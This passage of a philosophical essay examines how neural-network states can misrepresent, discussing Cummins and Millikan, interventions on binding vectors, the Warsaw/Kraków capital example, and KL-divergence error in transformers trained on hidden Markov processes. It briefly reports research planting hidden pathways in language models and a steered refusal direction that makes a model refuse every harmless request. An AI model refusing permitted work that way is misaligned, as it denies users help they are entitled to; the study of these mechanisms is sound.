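Content and target are harder to separate in their multiple-choice task. The researchers asked the model to classify a film review by letter, with the options listed as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". They then copied in the vectors for the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it from a prompt with the letters reversed. This was almost enough to reverse the letters the model gave, although the text at those points was the same in both prompts. The vectors must have held the letter as well as the option, with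 no separate tag to connect them.

These vectors may still have targets. Cummins's distinction concerns how a system uses a vehicle, so a vector meaning *negative is A* can still be an error if the model uses it for a list in which negative is C. Passing the transfer test is evidence that a network handles content and target separately, but a network that fails may still make errors in Cummins's sense.

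### States the network would never reach

Another worry is that an intervention may put the network into a state that no text would produce. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of one state, (*r*, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, *r*). Both states are on the edge of the disc, but the result, (*r*, *r*), is outside it, about 1.41*r* from the centre.

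In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's method of adding average differences and found that it moves vectors away from their natural distribution. They also built a toy network in which a similar change produced the expected answer, but for one input it did so only by activating a unit that was silent for every natural input. An experimenter would have seen the predicted result and learned nothing about how the network normally works. But they also say that such divergence is often harmless and does not by itself make a method invalid.

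There is some evidence on how often this happens in real models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to develop a detection method, then applied it to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one task, but only when the researchers prevented their search from using the genuine signal. These results are reassuring, but the tasks (verb agreement, pronouns and working out who was given something) differed from those in the experiments above, and the method is unreliable when every unit in a hidden pathway stays within its normal range.

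The objection is weaker against the experiments with stories and lists. Their main tests copied whole vectors from real runs, so the model had produced each vector itself, even if the vector's new surroundings were unusual. A pathway that the model never uses would also be unlikely to keep picking out the first drink in the original story.

### What a consumer theorist predicts

Even if we set these worries aside, the experiments do not favour Cummins over Millikan. For Millikan, the later layers are the consumer. They process Peru's vector in the same way wherever it appears, and they use the tag to determine whose country Peru is. Her theory therefore predicts every answer in the table about Alice and Bob.

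The experiments also identify content partly by its effects. We say that a vector represents Peru because it came from the word "Peru" and makes the model answer "Lima". Nobody compared relations among the country vectors with relations among the countries, as a structural theory of content would require. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes instead that a state's causal role, as a variable in an abstract model of the computation, sometimes captures its content well. This proposal fits the experiments at least as naturally as a structural theory does. The experiments show that what a vector represents does not depend on which person the model applies it to, but it may still depend on how the later layers use the vector.

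To investigate that, researchers would have to change the later layers and leave the vectors alone. Suppose they retrained the later layers to answer "Tokyo" when given Peru's vector. Cummins would say that the vector still represents Peru and that the new layers misread it, whereas Millikan would say that it comes to represent Japan once that reading has helped the network succeed. Both philosophers would agree about the output, so even this experiment would not settle the dispute.

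*Representation in large language models* has an example that seems to support Cummins. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Millikan can reply that other people read such maps correctly and that their success fixes what the map represents, but the vectors inside a network usually have no other readers.

The swaps also show only what a network treats a vector as being about, whereas a target is what the vector is *supposed* to represent. When the altered model outputs "Alice lives in Lima", we call this an error because we assume that the vector with her tag should represent the country the text gives her. A network could always match the tags the wrong way round, giving Alice's country to Bob and Bob's to Alice. If we replaced France with Peru, that network would output "Bob lives in Lima". The content would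 have moved with the vector and the tag would have stayed in place, so the network would pass the transfer test as easily as one that answered correctly.

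## What fixes a network state's target?

A programmer assigned targets to the chess program's variables, but nobody assigned targets to a trained network's vectors. The binding experiments show only what a network does with those vectors. To say that a network is wrong when it always gives Alice's country to Bob, we need a further fact that makes Alice's country the one it should have used.

Four things could fix a network state's target: the process that trained the network, the state's present role in later layers, the input that caused the state, or the purpose of a designer or user. These usually give the same target. For example, raters, users and most writers all favour the same answer to a question about a capital city. Williams gives an example in which the targets differ.

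### Poland moves its capital

Suppose a language model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. The capital then officially moves to Kraków, but the news spreads so slowly that most people still write "Warsaw", and so does the model, which nobody has retrained. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

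Williams uses the example to discuss the model's answer, but we can ask the same question about the internal state behind it. Take the vector from which the last layers produce "Warsaw", and assume for the sake of argument that it represents Warsaw. The vector is the same before and after the move, and the candidates disagree about whether it has become an error:

| What fixes the target | Target | Is the vector now in error? |
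|---|---|---|
| Training only to predict text | The city that most writers would name | No |
| Further training that rewards true answers | Poland's capital | Yes |
| Present role in later layers | Whatever those layers treat the vector as being about | Only if they treat it as being about the capital itself |
| The input | Something to do with Poland | Unsettled |
| A travel agent's purpose | Poland's capital | Yes |
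| The purpose of a linguist who studies what people write | The city that most writers would name | No |

### Likely text and true answers

The proposal that training fixes the target yields two answers, because most chatbots go through two kinds of training. Williams uses Shea's task functions to work out the standard of success that each kind sets. The first is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in existing text.

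Suppose that after the move, 95 per cent of new texts continue "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" and 5 per cent with "Kraków". With the usual loss of −log *p* (using natural logarithms), a model that gives the two cities those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.20. A model that reverses them, and so favours the truth, has an average loss of about 2.85. More pretraining would push the truthful model back towards "Warsaw". Williams argues that the likelihood of continuations, rather than their truth, changes the weights, although likely continuations are often true.

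The second kind of training uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. If the raters are looking for honest answers, they will start to prefer "Kraków" to "Warsaw" once they hear the news. Williams concludes that a model with this training can have the task of giving true answers, because the truth of its earlier answers helped cause its present behaviour.

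In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a similar view. They ask whether the states of a model trained only on text can be about the world, regardless of how people interpret them. For a state to be about something, they require that it carry information about that thing and that training selected it for carrying that information. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told us.

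For the second requirement, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. In their toy example, judges rank pairs of answers only by how true they are, and training makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. A state that helps the model give true answers then has the function of carrying information about the world, even if the model often invents facts. Those inventions count as errors because they fail to meet the standard set by training.

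However, Williams's reason for denying that pretraining selects for truth seems to apply to human feedback as well. He points out that pretraining cannot detect when a likely continuation is false. Human feedback also cannot detect when a preferred answer is false if the raters don't know it. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will go on rewarding "Warsaw". Their approval directly changes the weights, and truth matters only insofar as it affects what they approve of, much as it matters in pretraining by affecting what people write.

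The ratings still differ from the texts. When the raters hear the news, they will regard their recent ratings as mistakes, because someone asked them to reward true answers. The texts that said "Warsaw" remain good evidence of what people wrote. But this difference depends on the raters' instructions, and so on what the people running the training wanted. The best case for truth as the standard therefore combines the training history with a designer's purpose.

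### Designers and users

Purposes are an obvious source of targets for things that people make. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968 that moved virtual blocks in response to English commands. Its symbol for a block stands for virtual blocks because the program explicitly links the two, so nobody needs to investigate how earlier versions of the program succeeded to know what the symbol stands for.

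Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also gives the makers of language models a large role. He argues that these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. People mostly use the models to generate fictitious members of this class. On this view, whether "Warsaw" is a good answer depends on what the makers count as appropriate.

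The main difficulty is that these purposes mostly concern a model's output. A company may want true answers about Poland without knowing that a particular vector exists, whereas Winograd could say what each symbol in his program was for. Users also have different purposes, so the same vector can be an error for a travel agent and correct for a linguist who asks the same model the same question. Harding's stipulated tasks have the same drawback.

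Some critics think meaning here comes only from people's purposes. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper objected that all the meaning comes from the people who write the training text, choose the training goals and interpret the results. Another compared language models to PID controllers, simple devices that can, for example, keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune these for success too, and people decide what counts as success.

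But once people have chosen a standard, it holds even if they stop applying it. A shepherd decides which dogs to breed, but if one of their offspring runs to the wrong side of the flock, it has misjudged where the sheep are, even if the shepherd is asleep. It also isn't absurd to say that a controller's internal state can be wrong about the temperature of an oven.

### The model's task and the state's job

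The blog post also raises the question of which part of an AI system has content when the system combines a language model with search, memory and other tools. Suppose an assistant produces the vector for Warsaw, then looks up the capital and answers "Kraków". The assistant has done what its user wanted, but whether the vector was an error depends on the function of the part of the system that produced it.

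The same distinction applies within a single network. Williams imagined a model that predicts text by starting from the real capital. After the capital moves, the state that represents it is wrong, but the model still correctly predicts that most people will write "Warsaw", because they happen to make the same mistake about Poland. A second model might give the same answer without any internal error, by going directly from the word "Poland" to the word people usually write, without representing the capital at all.

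The reverse can happen in a model trained to be truthful. It may contain a state for what most people believe, which helps it understand their questions. This state would still be correct after the move, even if the model's answer was now false.

Williams proposes strengthening a network's match with the world and its match with text separately, a test that could help to tell such models apart. For a model trained with human feedback, he would count true answers instead of likely ones. The two measures could lead to different conclusions about which match a model exploits, so researchers need to settle the model's task before they can use the test to find out what the model's parts are doing.

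But pretraining rewards only likely text, so why would a state have the function of tracking the capital? Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that representing the world is often the most efficient way to predict text, because each fact can be described in many ways. A model that learned the capitals of 195 countries separately for each of 50 phrasings would have to learn 9,750 combinations, but it could instead learn 195 capitals and 50 phrasings.

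Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activation space that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed a square's state from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary language models, and expect pretraining alone to produce states about the world only in limited areas.

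The economy argument supports shared states better than it supports states about the world. A state whose job is to hold *the usual answer* would save as much as one whose job is to hold *the capital*. The two are hard to separate in Othello, because a complete list of the moves determines the position on the board. They differ more clearly when groups of writers give different answers. A model that has to predict what children, historians and novelists write might do better to represent the real capital once and adjust for each group than to store a separate answer for each. States about the world therefore seem most plausible where the texts disagree in ways that knowing the facts would help to predict. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a network's contents may not match human concepts, so its target might be neither *the capital* nor *the usual answer*.

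### What did training optimise the state for?

If a state's job depends on training, examining the finished network may not be enough to identify that job. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues this in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue with the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose training optimised a vector to respond to horses, but it sometimes responds to cows at night. A researcher who looks only at what activates the vector may decide that it means *horse or cow at night*. Recognising the cows as mistakes requires knowing what training optimised the vector for. Wentworth presents this appeal to training as one workable approach to misrepresentation, without endorsing it as the right one.

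Petersen adds that a language model's statement that the Earth is flat may be an error only relative to us, like a false sentence in Wikipedia. By its own standard, the model may be predicting the next words well. The same could apply to "Warsaw" after the move, if the model has only been pretrained.

One reader of the dialogue replied that error consists in bad predictions, regardless of how the vector came about. If the vector led the network to predict that it would see a horse, and a torch shone on the animal reveals a cow, then the network was wrong. If it predicted an even chance of brown fur or black and white patches, then *horse or cow at night* may accurately describe what the vector means. The reader also wanted to allow for mistakes about things that never affected anyone's survival, such as confusing a star with a comet.

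This reply offers a good way to find errors, because it is based on what a state leads the network to do next. But it doesn't settle what the network's predictions are about. A language model's output can be treated as a prediction about Poland or about text, and after Poland's capital moves, only the prediction about Poland is wrong. If we choose text because the loss function scores it, we are again using training to fix the target. At least for language models, the reply is therefore a weaker rival to the historical view than it first appears.

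Other readers raised harder problems. If nobody in the training data ever met a cow at night, training never penalised the vector for responding to one. One reader therefore suggested defining a state's function by future selection. On this view, the response to cows is a malfunction if later experience will remove it. In Williams's example, feedback from well-informed raters would remove "Warsaw", while more pretraining on uninformed texts would preserve it. But a state's target today would then depend on what a company does next year, and a model switched off tonight would have no target.

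Another objection is that training selects whole networks rather than their parts. One reader imagined a network whose later layers recognize objects perfectly by combining components that each respond to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines. No component would then have the job of detecting horses. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss, so it acts on the parts more directly than this objection suggests. But a weight can lower the loss by helping slightly with hundreds of different predictions, and such a weight probably doesn't have any one job.

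Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more generally that theories based on selection can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. They explain what a system's states represent, but they assume that the system already uses those states to guide what it does. This objection seems less serious for neural networks than for animals. Even with random weights, later layers depend on earlier ones, and training can shape them together without requiring any state to have content already. Wu also treats the origin of representation as a separate problem from what determines a state's content, so the objection does not show that training can't fix a target once a network has representations.

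### Old states under a new standard

Human feedback usually comes after a model has acquired most of its abilities in pretraining. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that feedback can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it barely improves the output. This is a fair reply, and by 2026 they could add that such training had become much more central to what models can do. But the reply raises the question of whether a state can acquire a new target if feedback leaves the state itself almost unchanged.

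Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, measured how much models change during *post-training*, which includes training on example answers and often human feedback. In one experiment, a model labelled statements as true or false. The researchers ran it on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one about Seattle. They then copied one internal state at a time from the first run into the second and recorded how far the model shifted towards "TRUE".

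This gave them a map of the layers and words at which the copied state made a difference. For the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues had set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, so these figures mainly show that the strongest effects stayed in the same places, and the states themselves could still have changed.

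Copying states between models gave more direct evidence. States from the original model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the original. Post-training had apparently kept the old ways of representing facts and added new ones. The direction given by the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements also carried over. A probe using the original model's direction told true statements about cities from false ones in the post-trained model with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 per cent for a probe using the post-trained model's own direction.

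Post-training changed how the Llama model refused requests. When the researchers added the post-trained model's refusal direction to its states, it refused every harmless request. When they added the original model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8 per cent of them. The post-trained model's direction is largely new, so if training fixes targets, post-training is the natural place to look for that direction's target.

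The old states are the harder case because a target can change while its vehicle stays the same. Suppose a town turns its tram lines into cycle paths and gives cyclists the old tram map. If one of the paths detours around a school, the unchanged map is now wrong there. Similarly, a vector that once had to match what people write could later have to match the facts.

But on a historical view, the old state gets a new target only if the new training helps to explain why the state is still there. Feedback does this if the state survived because changing it would have made the model's answers worse, but not if nothing in the feedback affected it. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly limit their claim to subjects on which the feedback emphasised accuracy. If raters never saw a question about capitals, the vector for Warsaw may still have only its old target.

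The results from Du and colleagues do not distinguish these cases. Researchers could slightly disturb the vector, give the model another round of feedback, and check whether the feedback restores the vector. They could then repeat the experiment with the same amount of ordinary pretraining in place of the feedback. If only the feedback restored the vector, that would be good evidence that the model's success at answering truthfully now maintains it.

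A better test would also need different statements, such as ones about Kraków, to distinguish a direction for *true* from a direction for *what people usually say*. Most texts presumably get the true statements about cities in the current test right, so both directions would pass it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical states can have different targets. They imagine one model that goes through pretraining and post-training, and another that goes through pretraining alone but ends up, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights. In their view, any states that feedback connects to the world in the first model lack that connection in the second. The first model's vector for Warsaw could therefore be an error when the second model's identical vector is not. Shea accepts the same kind of consequence for Swampman.

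This is the main drawback of the proposal that training fixes the target. No experiment on the two finished models could reveal the difference, and knowing about it would not help predict what either model does next. In practice, however, companies know how they trained their models, and a coincidence like this will never happen.

Different training histories can also leave internal differences that don't show in behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks with different early training and the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike, but differences in their internal states lasted through 50,000 further updates. If early training counted as much as later training in fixing targets, two such networks could have different targets while behaving alike. It seems more reasonable to give most weight to the training that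 has recently maintained a state. This would also allow the tram map to become a cycling map.

### The present role of a state

The identical models are a good reason to ignore training history. The way the later layers use a vector now is enough to explain the model's answer, and researchers can study it without knowing how the model was trained. On this view, the two vectors for Warsaw must have the same target because the later layers use them in the same way.

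A role can be bad, as in the network that always assigns Alice's country to Bob, but nothing in the role itself makes it a mistake. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) accepts that formal descriptions of what a network's vectors refer to have a similar limit, since they do not explain why a particular referent is correct.

A state's role also depends on the rest of the network. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), researchers moved an internal state from one language model into another. The state had measurable effects in the second model, but the text it produced differed in content from the first model's. This fits Millikan's view that a vehicle needs the right consumer, but it does not show which model used the state correctly.

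The way a single model represents an answer can even change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3, a Google language model, that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They scored it like this:

margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

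In a made-up example, the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the direction now ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answers. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative. This might only have shown that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. This made the new direction work in both settings.

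Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model a conversation about whether it was conscious, and another in which it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal happened even when the model had not written its side of the conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. They think the model may have been representing what was true for the character it was playing.

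Neither the model's weights nor its training history changed during these conversations. The states became wrong if their target is the truth, but they may have been correct throughout if their target is what the character would say. Knowing their present role would help us decide which target they have only if we already knew whether training gave the model the job of playing the character or of keeping track of the facts while playing it.

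### The input

The conversation affects the model as part of its input, and this input is an attractive candidate for what fixes the target because it can change the target without changing the network. Similarly, the pieces on the board determine which position CURRENT_POSITION should represent. Changing the country in a question from Poland to China, for example, changes which country the model's answer should be about. Collins similarly used causes to determine what perceptual states are about.

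But causation alone does not determine which cause is the target. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help to cause someone's perception of the dog. A question about Poland also has a chain of causes, including the word "Poland", the person who typed it and, less directly, the country. For a model that receives only text, the immediate cause is always text, so if the immediate cause fixed the target, the model could never be wrong about anything except text.

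Even if we somehow select the country from this chain, the input does not determine what the vector should match about the country. The target could be Poland's capital, its largest city or the city people most often mention with it. The input works better as part of an answer. Training could give a state the function of representing *the capital of the country in the question*, and the question would supply the country. Cummins's intenders work in much the same way.

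Instructions in the input can also determine which standard applies. Suppose someone asks a model trained to follow instructions to complete a sentence about Poland's capital as a typical newspaper would. "Warsaw" is then correct, even after the move. If they then ask where the capital actually is, "Warsaw" is an error. The model's training is the same in both cases, but it has taught the model to treat the two requests differently.

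In the conversation about consciousness, the input leaves the target unclear, because nobody tells the model whether to stay in character or keep to the facts. Its training may have rewarded both, so there may be no definite answer to whether the reversed states are errors.

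## Measuring error in networks whose correct internal state is known

It is hard to say what a language model's state should have been in a conversation about consciousness. In small artificial settings, researchers can calculate the correct state exactly and measure how far the network's state is from it, though someone still has to decide what counts as correct.

### Misrepresentation as a divergence

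Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, proposed a measure of this kind. They discuss the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts an internal model to reduce its prediction errors. On their view, the model represents the world because causal relations among its parts mirror causal relations among things outside it. Each part gets its content from its place in the model. For example, a state represents dogs partly because it leads the system to predict barking.

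Such a model gives probabilities to hypotheses, so Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* over the same possibilities, this is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

The sum covers every possibility *i*. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

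Suppose something hidden can be in one of three states. The correct probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the network's state represents them as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence is:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

So if we scored both sets of probabilities with the usual loss of −log *p*, the network's would do worse by 0.085 nats on average. The divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and Kiefer and Hohwy put the system's own first, which gives about 0.092 nats here. Checking that the network is as uncertain as it should be would not be enough, because different distributions can be equally uncertain, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out. For instance, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are equally uncertain, but the divergence between them is 0.63 nats.

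At another moment the evidence may be weaker, so that the correct probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The same network state, with the same content, then has a divergence of zero because its target has changed. The divergence therefore measures the mismatch between content and target, which is what Cummins took error to be.

Kiefer and Hohwy measure error in two ways. Their internal measure compares the system's quick estimate of what is causing its sensory input with the probabilities that its own model implies. For example, the system may estimate that the dog is out for a walk when its model implies that the dog is probably in its pen. Their external measure compares the model's probabilities with the actual probabilities in the environment. The system can use the internal measure to learn, but only an outside observer could calculate the external one.

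The internal measure can be zero even when the system is badly wrong. If a system's model implies that dogs bleat, it can reason perfectly from that model and still mistake a sheep for a dog. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that this measure is relative to the model. They argue that it will tend to track the external measure over time, because the world keeps correcting the model's predictions.

They also acknowledge, in a footnote, that a model could not misrepresent anything if it represented only the hypothetical world that exactly matched it. This is the problem of the bad map of Paris. They answer that misrepresentation requires an independent standard of comparison, which need not be the actual world. The formula cannot supply this standard, since it applies equally well to any two distributions.

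Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, denies that these models represent anything. He argues that nobody has shown them to be structurally similar to their supposed targets, and that even if they were, they would not function as representations. Experiments on artificial networks can at least address the first point when the environment is simple enough for researchers to know its structure in advance.

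### Networks trained on a hidden process

A *hidden Markov model* is a simple environment of this kind. This process is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities, and then produces a symbol that depends partly on its state. An observer sees only the symbols.

The experiments below mostly use Mess3, a family of these processes with three states and three letters. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15. It then produces the letter for its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each of the other letters with probability 0.2.

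To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs a probability for each hidden state. Together, these probabilities are the observer's *belief state*. It starts at one third for each state. If the first letter is A, it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may then move to another state, which changes the belief state to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the second letter is B, the observer multiplies these numbers by each state's chance of producing a B (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new belief state is about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

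An error in the belief state can be much larger than the resulting error in the prediction. In this process, the correct belief state, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), gives probabilities of about (0.41, 0.30, 0.28) for the next letter, and the network's belief state, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), gives about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30). The divergence between the predictions is only 0.004 nats, compared with 0.085 for the belief states.

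In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to predict the next letter in a version of Mess3. It had four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers, and its training data contained only letters. Each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to predict it from the network's last layer.

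The probe reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state was paired with each input, the probe placed every point near the middle of the triangle, so the pattern depended on the correct pairing.

In Mess3, predictions for the next letter have the same arrangement as the belief states, so the network may store only those predictions. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which repeatedly produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit of a group doesn't change the prediction for the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's states matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-digit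 predictions (0.31). The match with belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all the layers.

These results answer Facchin's first objection for these small networks, but not his second. Shai and colleagues showed that the structure was there but did not test whether the network used it.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar structure in six open language models. Without training the models, they prompted them with long sequences of letters from 40 hidden processes. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that the probes read. The predictions became much worse when they inserted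 an unrelated belief state, but stayed about as good as before when they inserted the appropriate one.

For most combinations of model and process, the researchers could also extract better predictions from the model's middle layers than the model produced. This resembles what Cummins and his colleagues call unexploited content, because the activations carry information that the later layers do not fully use.

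### How the probe affects the measured error

To calculate a divergence for one of these networks, researchers have to convert an activation vector into a few probabilities. They usually do this with a probe fitted so that its output is as close as possible to the correct belief states. This treats the belief state as the target from the start and can hide errors.

Suppose a network seems too cautious because it always stores a point halfway between the correct belief state and the middle of the triangle. A fitted probe will double every point's distance from the middle and recover the correct belief states. Whether the network is really too cautious depends on how its later layers read the stored points. If they double the distances too, there is no error. This is the same problem as the upside-down card, with a change of scale instead of direction.

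Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how much the choice of probe matters by returning to the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They compared an ordinary linear probe with a *ridge* probe, which pays a penalty for large weights. Along each of the main directions in which the activations vary, the weight is:

weight = covariance with the belief state / (variance + penalty)

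Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get a large weight. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10. A penalty of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.01. The same penalty only reduces the weight of a direction with a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4 from 0.5 to 0.49. In the real network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for about 92 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

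The ordinary probe recovered the belief states with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The best ridge probe had an error of about 0.004, and its version of the triangle was visibly distorted. But when Emneby and colleagues changed the network's state in the directions that the ordinary probe used, the output hardly changed. When they used the ridge probe's directions instead, the output changed roughly as it should if the network had moved to the new belief state.

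So the network looks almost perfect through one probe and noticeably inaccurate through the other. On Shea's view the ridge probe is the better guide, because later processing responds to what it measures. The distortion is probably not just a side effect of the penalty, since a separate method that searched directly for effective directions also gave a distorted triangle. Cummins could say that the network also contains the accurate structure but leaves it unexploited. Either way, we must decide which of a network's relations carry content before we can assign it a single measured error. Balcells and colleagues also used ordinary probes, but their interventions did affect the predictions, so the problem does not arise for every ordinary probe.

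A good fit may not result from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and compared them with untrained copies. In the version with the most informative symbols, probes recovered the belief states with an average divergence of 0.029 nats when applied to the trained networks and 0.032 when applied to the untrained ones. Using only the last four symbols worked about as well. These symbols largely determine the belief state here, so a probe can recover it from almost any network state that preserves them.

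### Errors that the architecture imposes

Some of a network's errors may be unavoidable because of its design. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a separate one-layer transformer on each of many versions of Mess3. In that layer, attention first gathers information from earlier letters, and a second stage then processes the result at each position.

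The correct calculation takes the letters in order and multiplies probabilities at each step, but attention only adds up separate contributions from the letters. The researchers therefore worked out the belief state that a sum of this kind would give:

constrained belief = π + Σ [P(state now | one earlier letter) − π]

Here π is the starting distribution, one third for each state, and the sum covers every letter so far. In the earlier sequence A, B, the A alone gives probabilities of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) for the present state, and the B alone gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Adding their differences from π to π itself gives about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), whereas the correct belief state is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The divergence is about 0.009 nats.

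For a broad range of settings, the vectors after attention closely matched this formula. After the second stage, they closely matched the correct belief states.

The vectors after attention are errors only if their target is the correct belief state. It seems more natural to say that their function is to give the second stage something it can turn into the correct belief state. On that view, they are not errors just because they differ from that state.

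Networks with a single attention head are a better candidate for forced errors. In a version of Mess3 where the process always leaves its current state, an A makes state 1 more likely now, less likely at the next step and more likely at the step after that, because the letter's influence is multiplied by −0.5 at each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot reproduce this alternation. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head captured the belief states incompletely and made worse predictions, and that adding a second head solved the problem. A single head has this limitation whenever the probability of moving to each of the other states is above one third.

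The one-head network cannot avoid these errors, but they may not be forced in Cummins's sense, which requires that the network's scheme contain no correct vehicle. The activation vectors have 64 numbers, more than enough to represent a triangle, but the network has no way to reach some of the points. It may be more like people who lose track of nested clauses that English grammar allows.

Someone could reply that a point the network never reaches does not belong to its scheme. Researchers might be able to test this by inserting the missing points after attention in a one-head network and checking whether the second stage turns them into good predictions. If it does, a correct vehicle was available and the network failed to produce it. If it does not, nothing in the network uses those points as belief states, and it would be reasonable to call the errors forced.

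In clearer cases, the scheme itself is too small. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a network stores its beliefs about independent parts of a process separately. For five parts with three states each, a single joint distribution needs 242 numbers, but five separate ones need only 10. However, separate distributions can't represent connections between the parts. Suppose two hidden coins always land the same way up, so that the correct probabilities are 0.5 for two heads and 0.5 for two tails. A scheme that stores one probability for each coin can do no better than 0.25 for each of the four combinations, which diverges from the correct distribution by about 0.69 nats. If the network has no other scheme for the coins, it can't avoid this error.

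This drawback does not always arise. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that, for one class of processes with two interacting agents, beliefs that start separable stay separable as new symbols arrive.

Kiefer and Hohwy discuss a similar limit in a system that has one hypothesis for *dog or sheep* instead of one for each animal. If dogs in the area weigh about 20 kilograms and sheep about 70, a single bell curve for both will be centred on about 45, a weight that hardly any of the animals have. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between this kind of ignorance and misrepresentation. That is plausible for the system's predictions about weight, but it is harder to accept that the system is wrong when it classifies a particular sheep as *dog or sheep*.

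### The best estimate and the actual state

In most of these experiments, the target was the best estimate that an ideal observer could make from the symbols. But the process is also in one definite state. Suppose the best estimate is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the process is actually in state 2. Someone who takes the actual state as the target should compare the network with (0, 1, 0) instead:

| Network's probabilities | Divergence from the best estimate | Divergence from the actual state |
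|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 1.61 |
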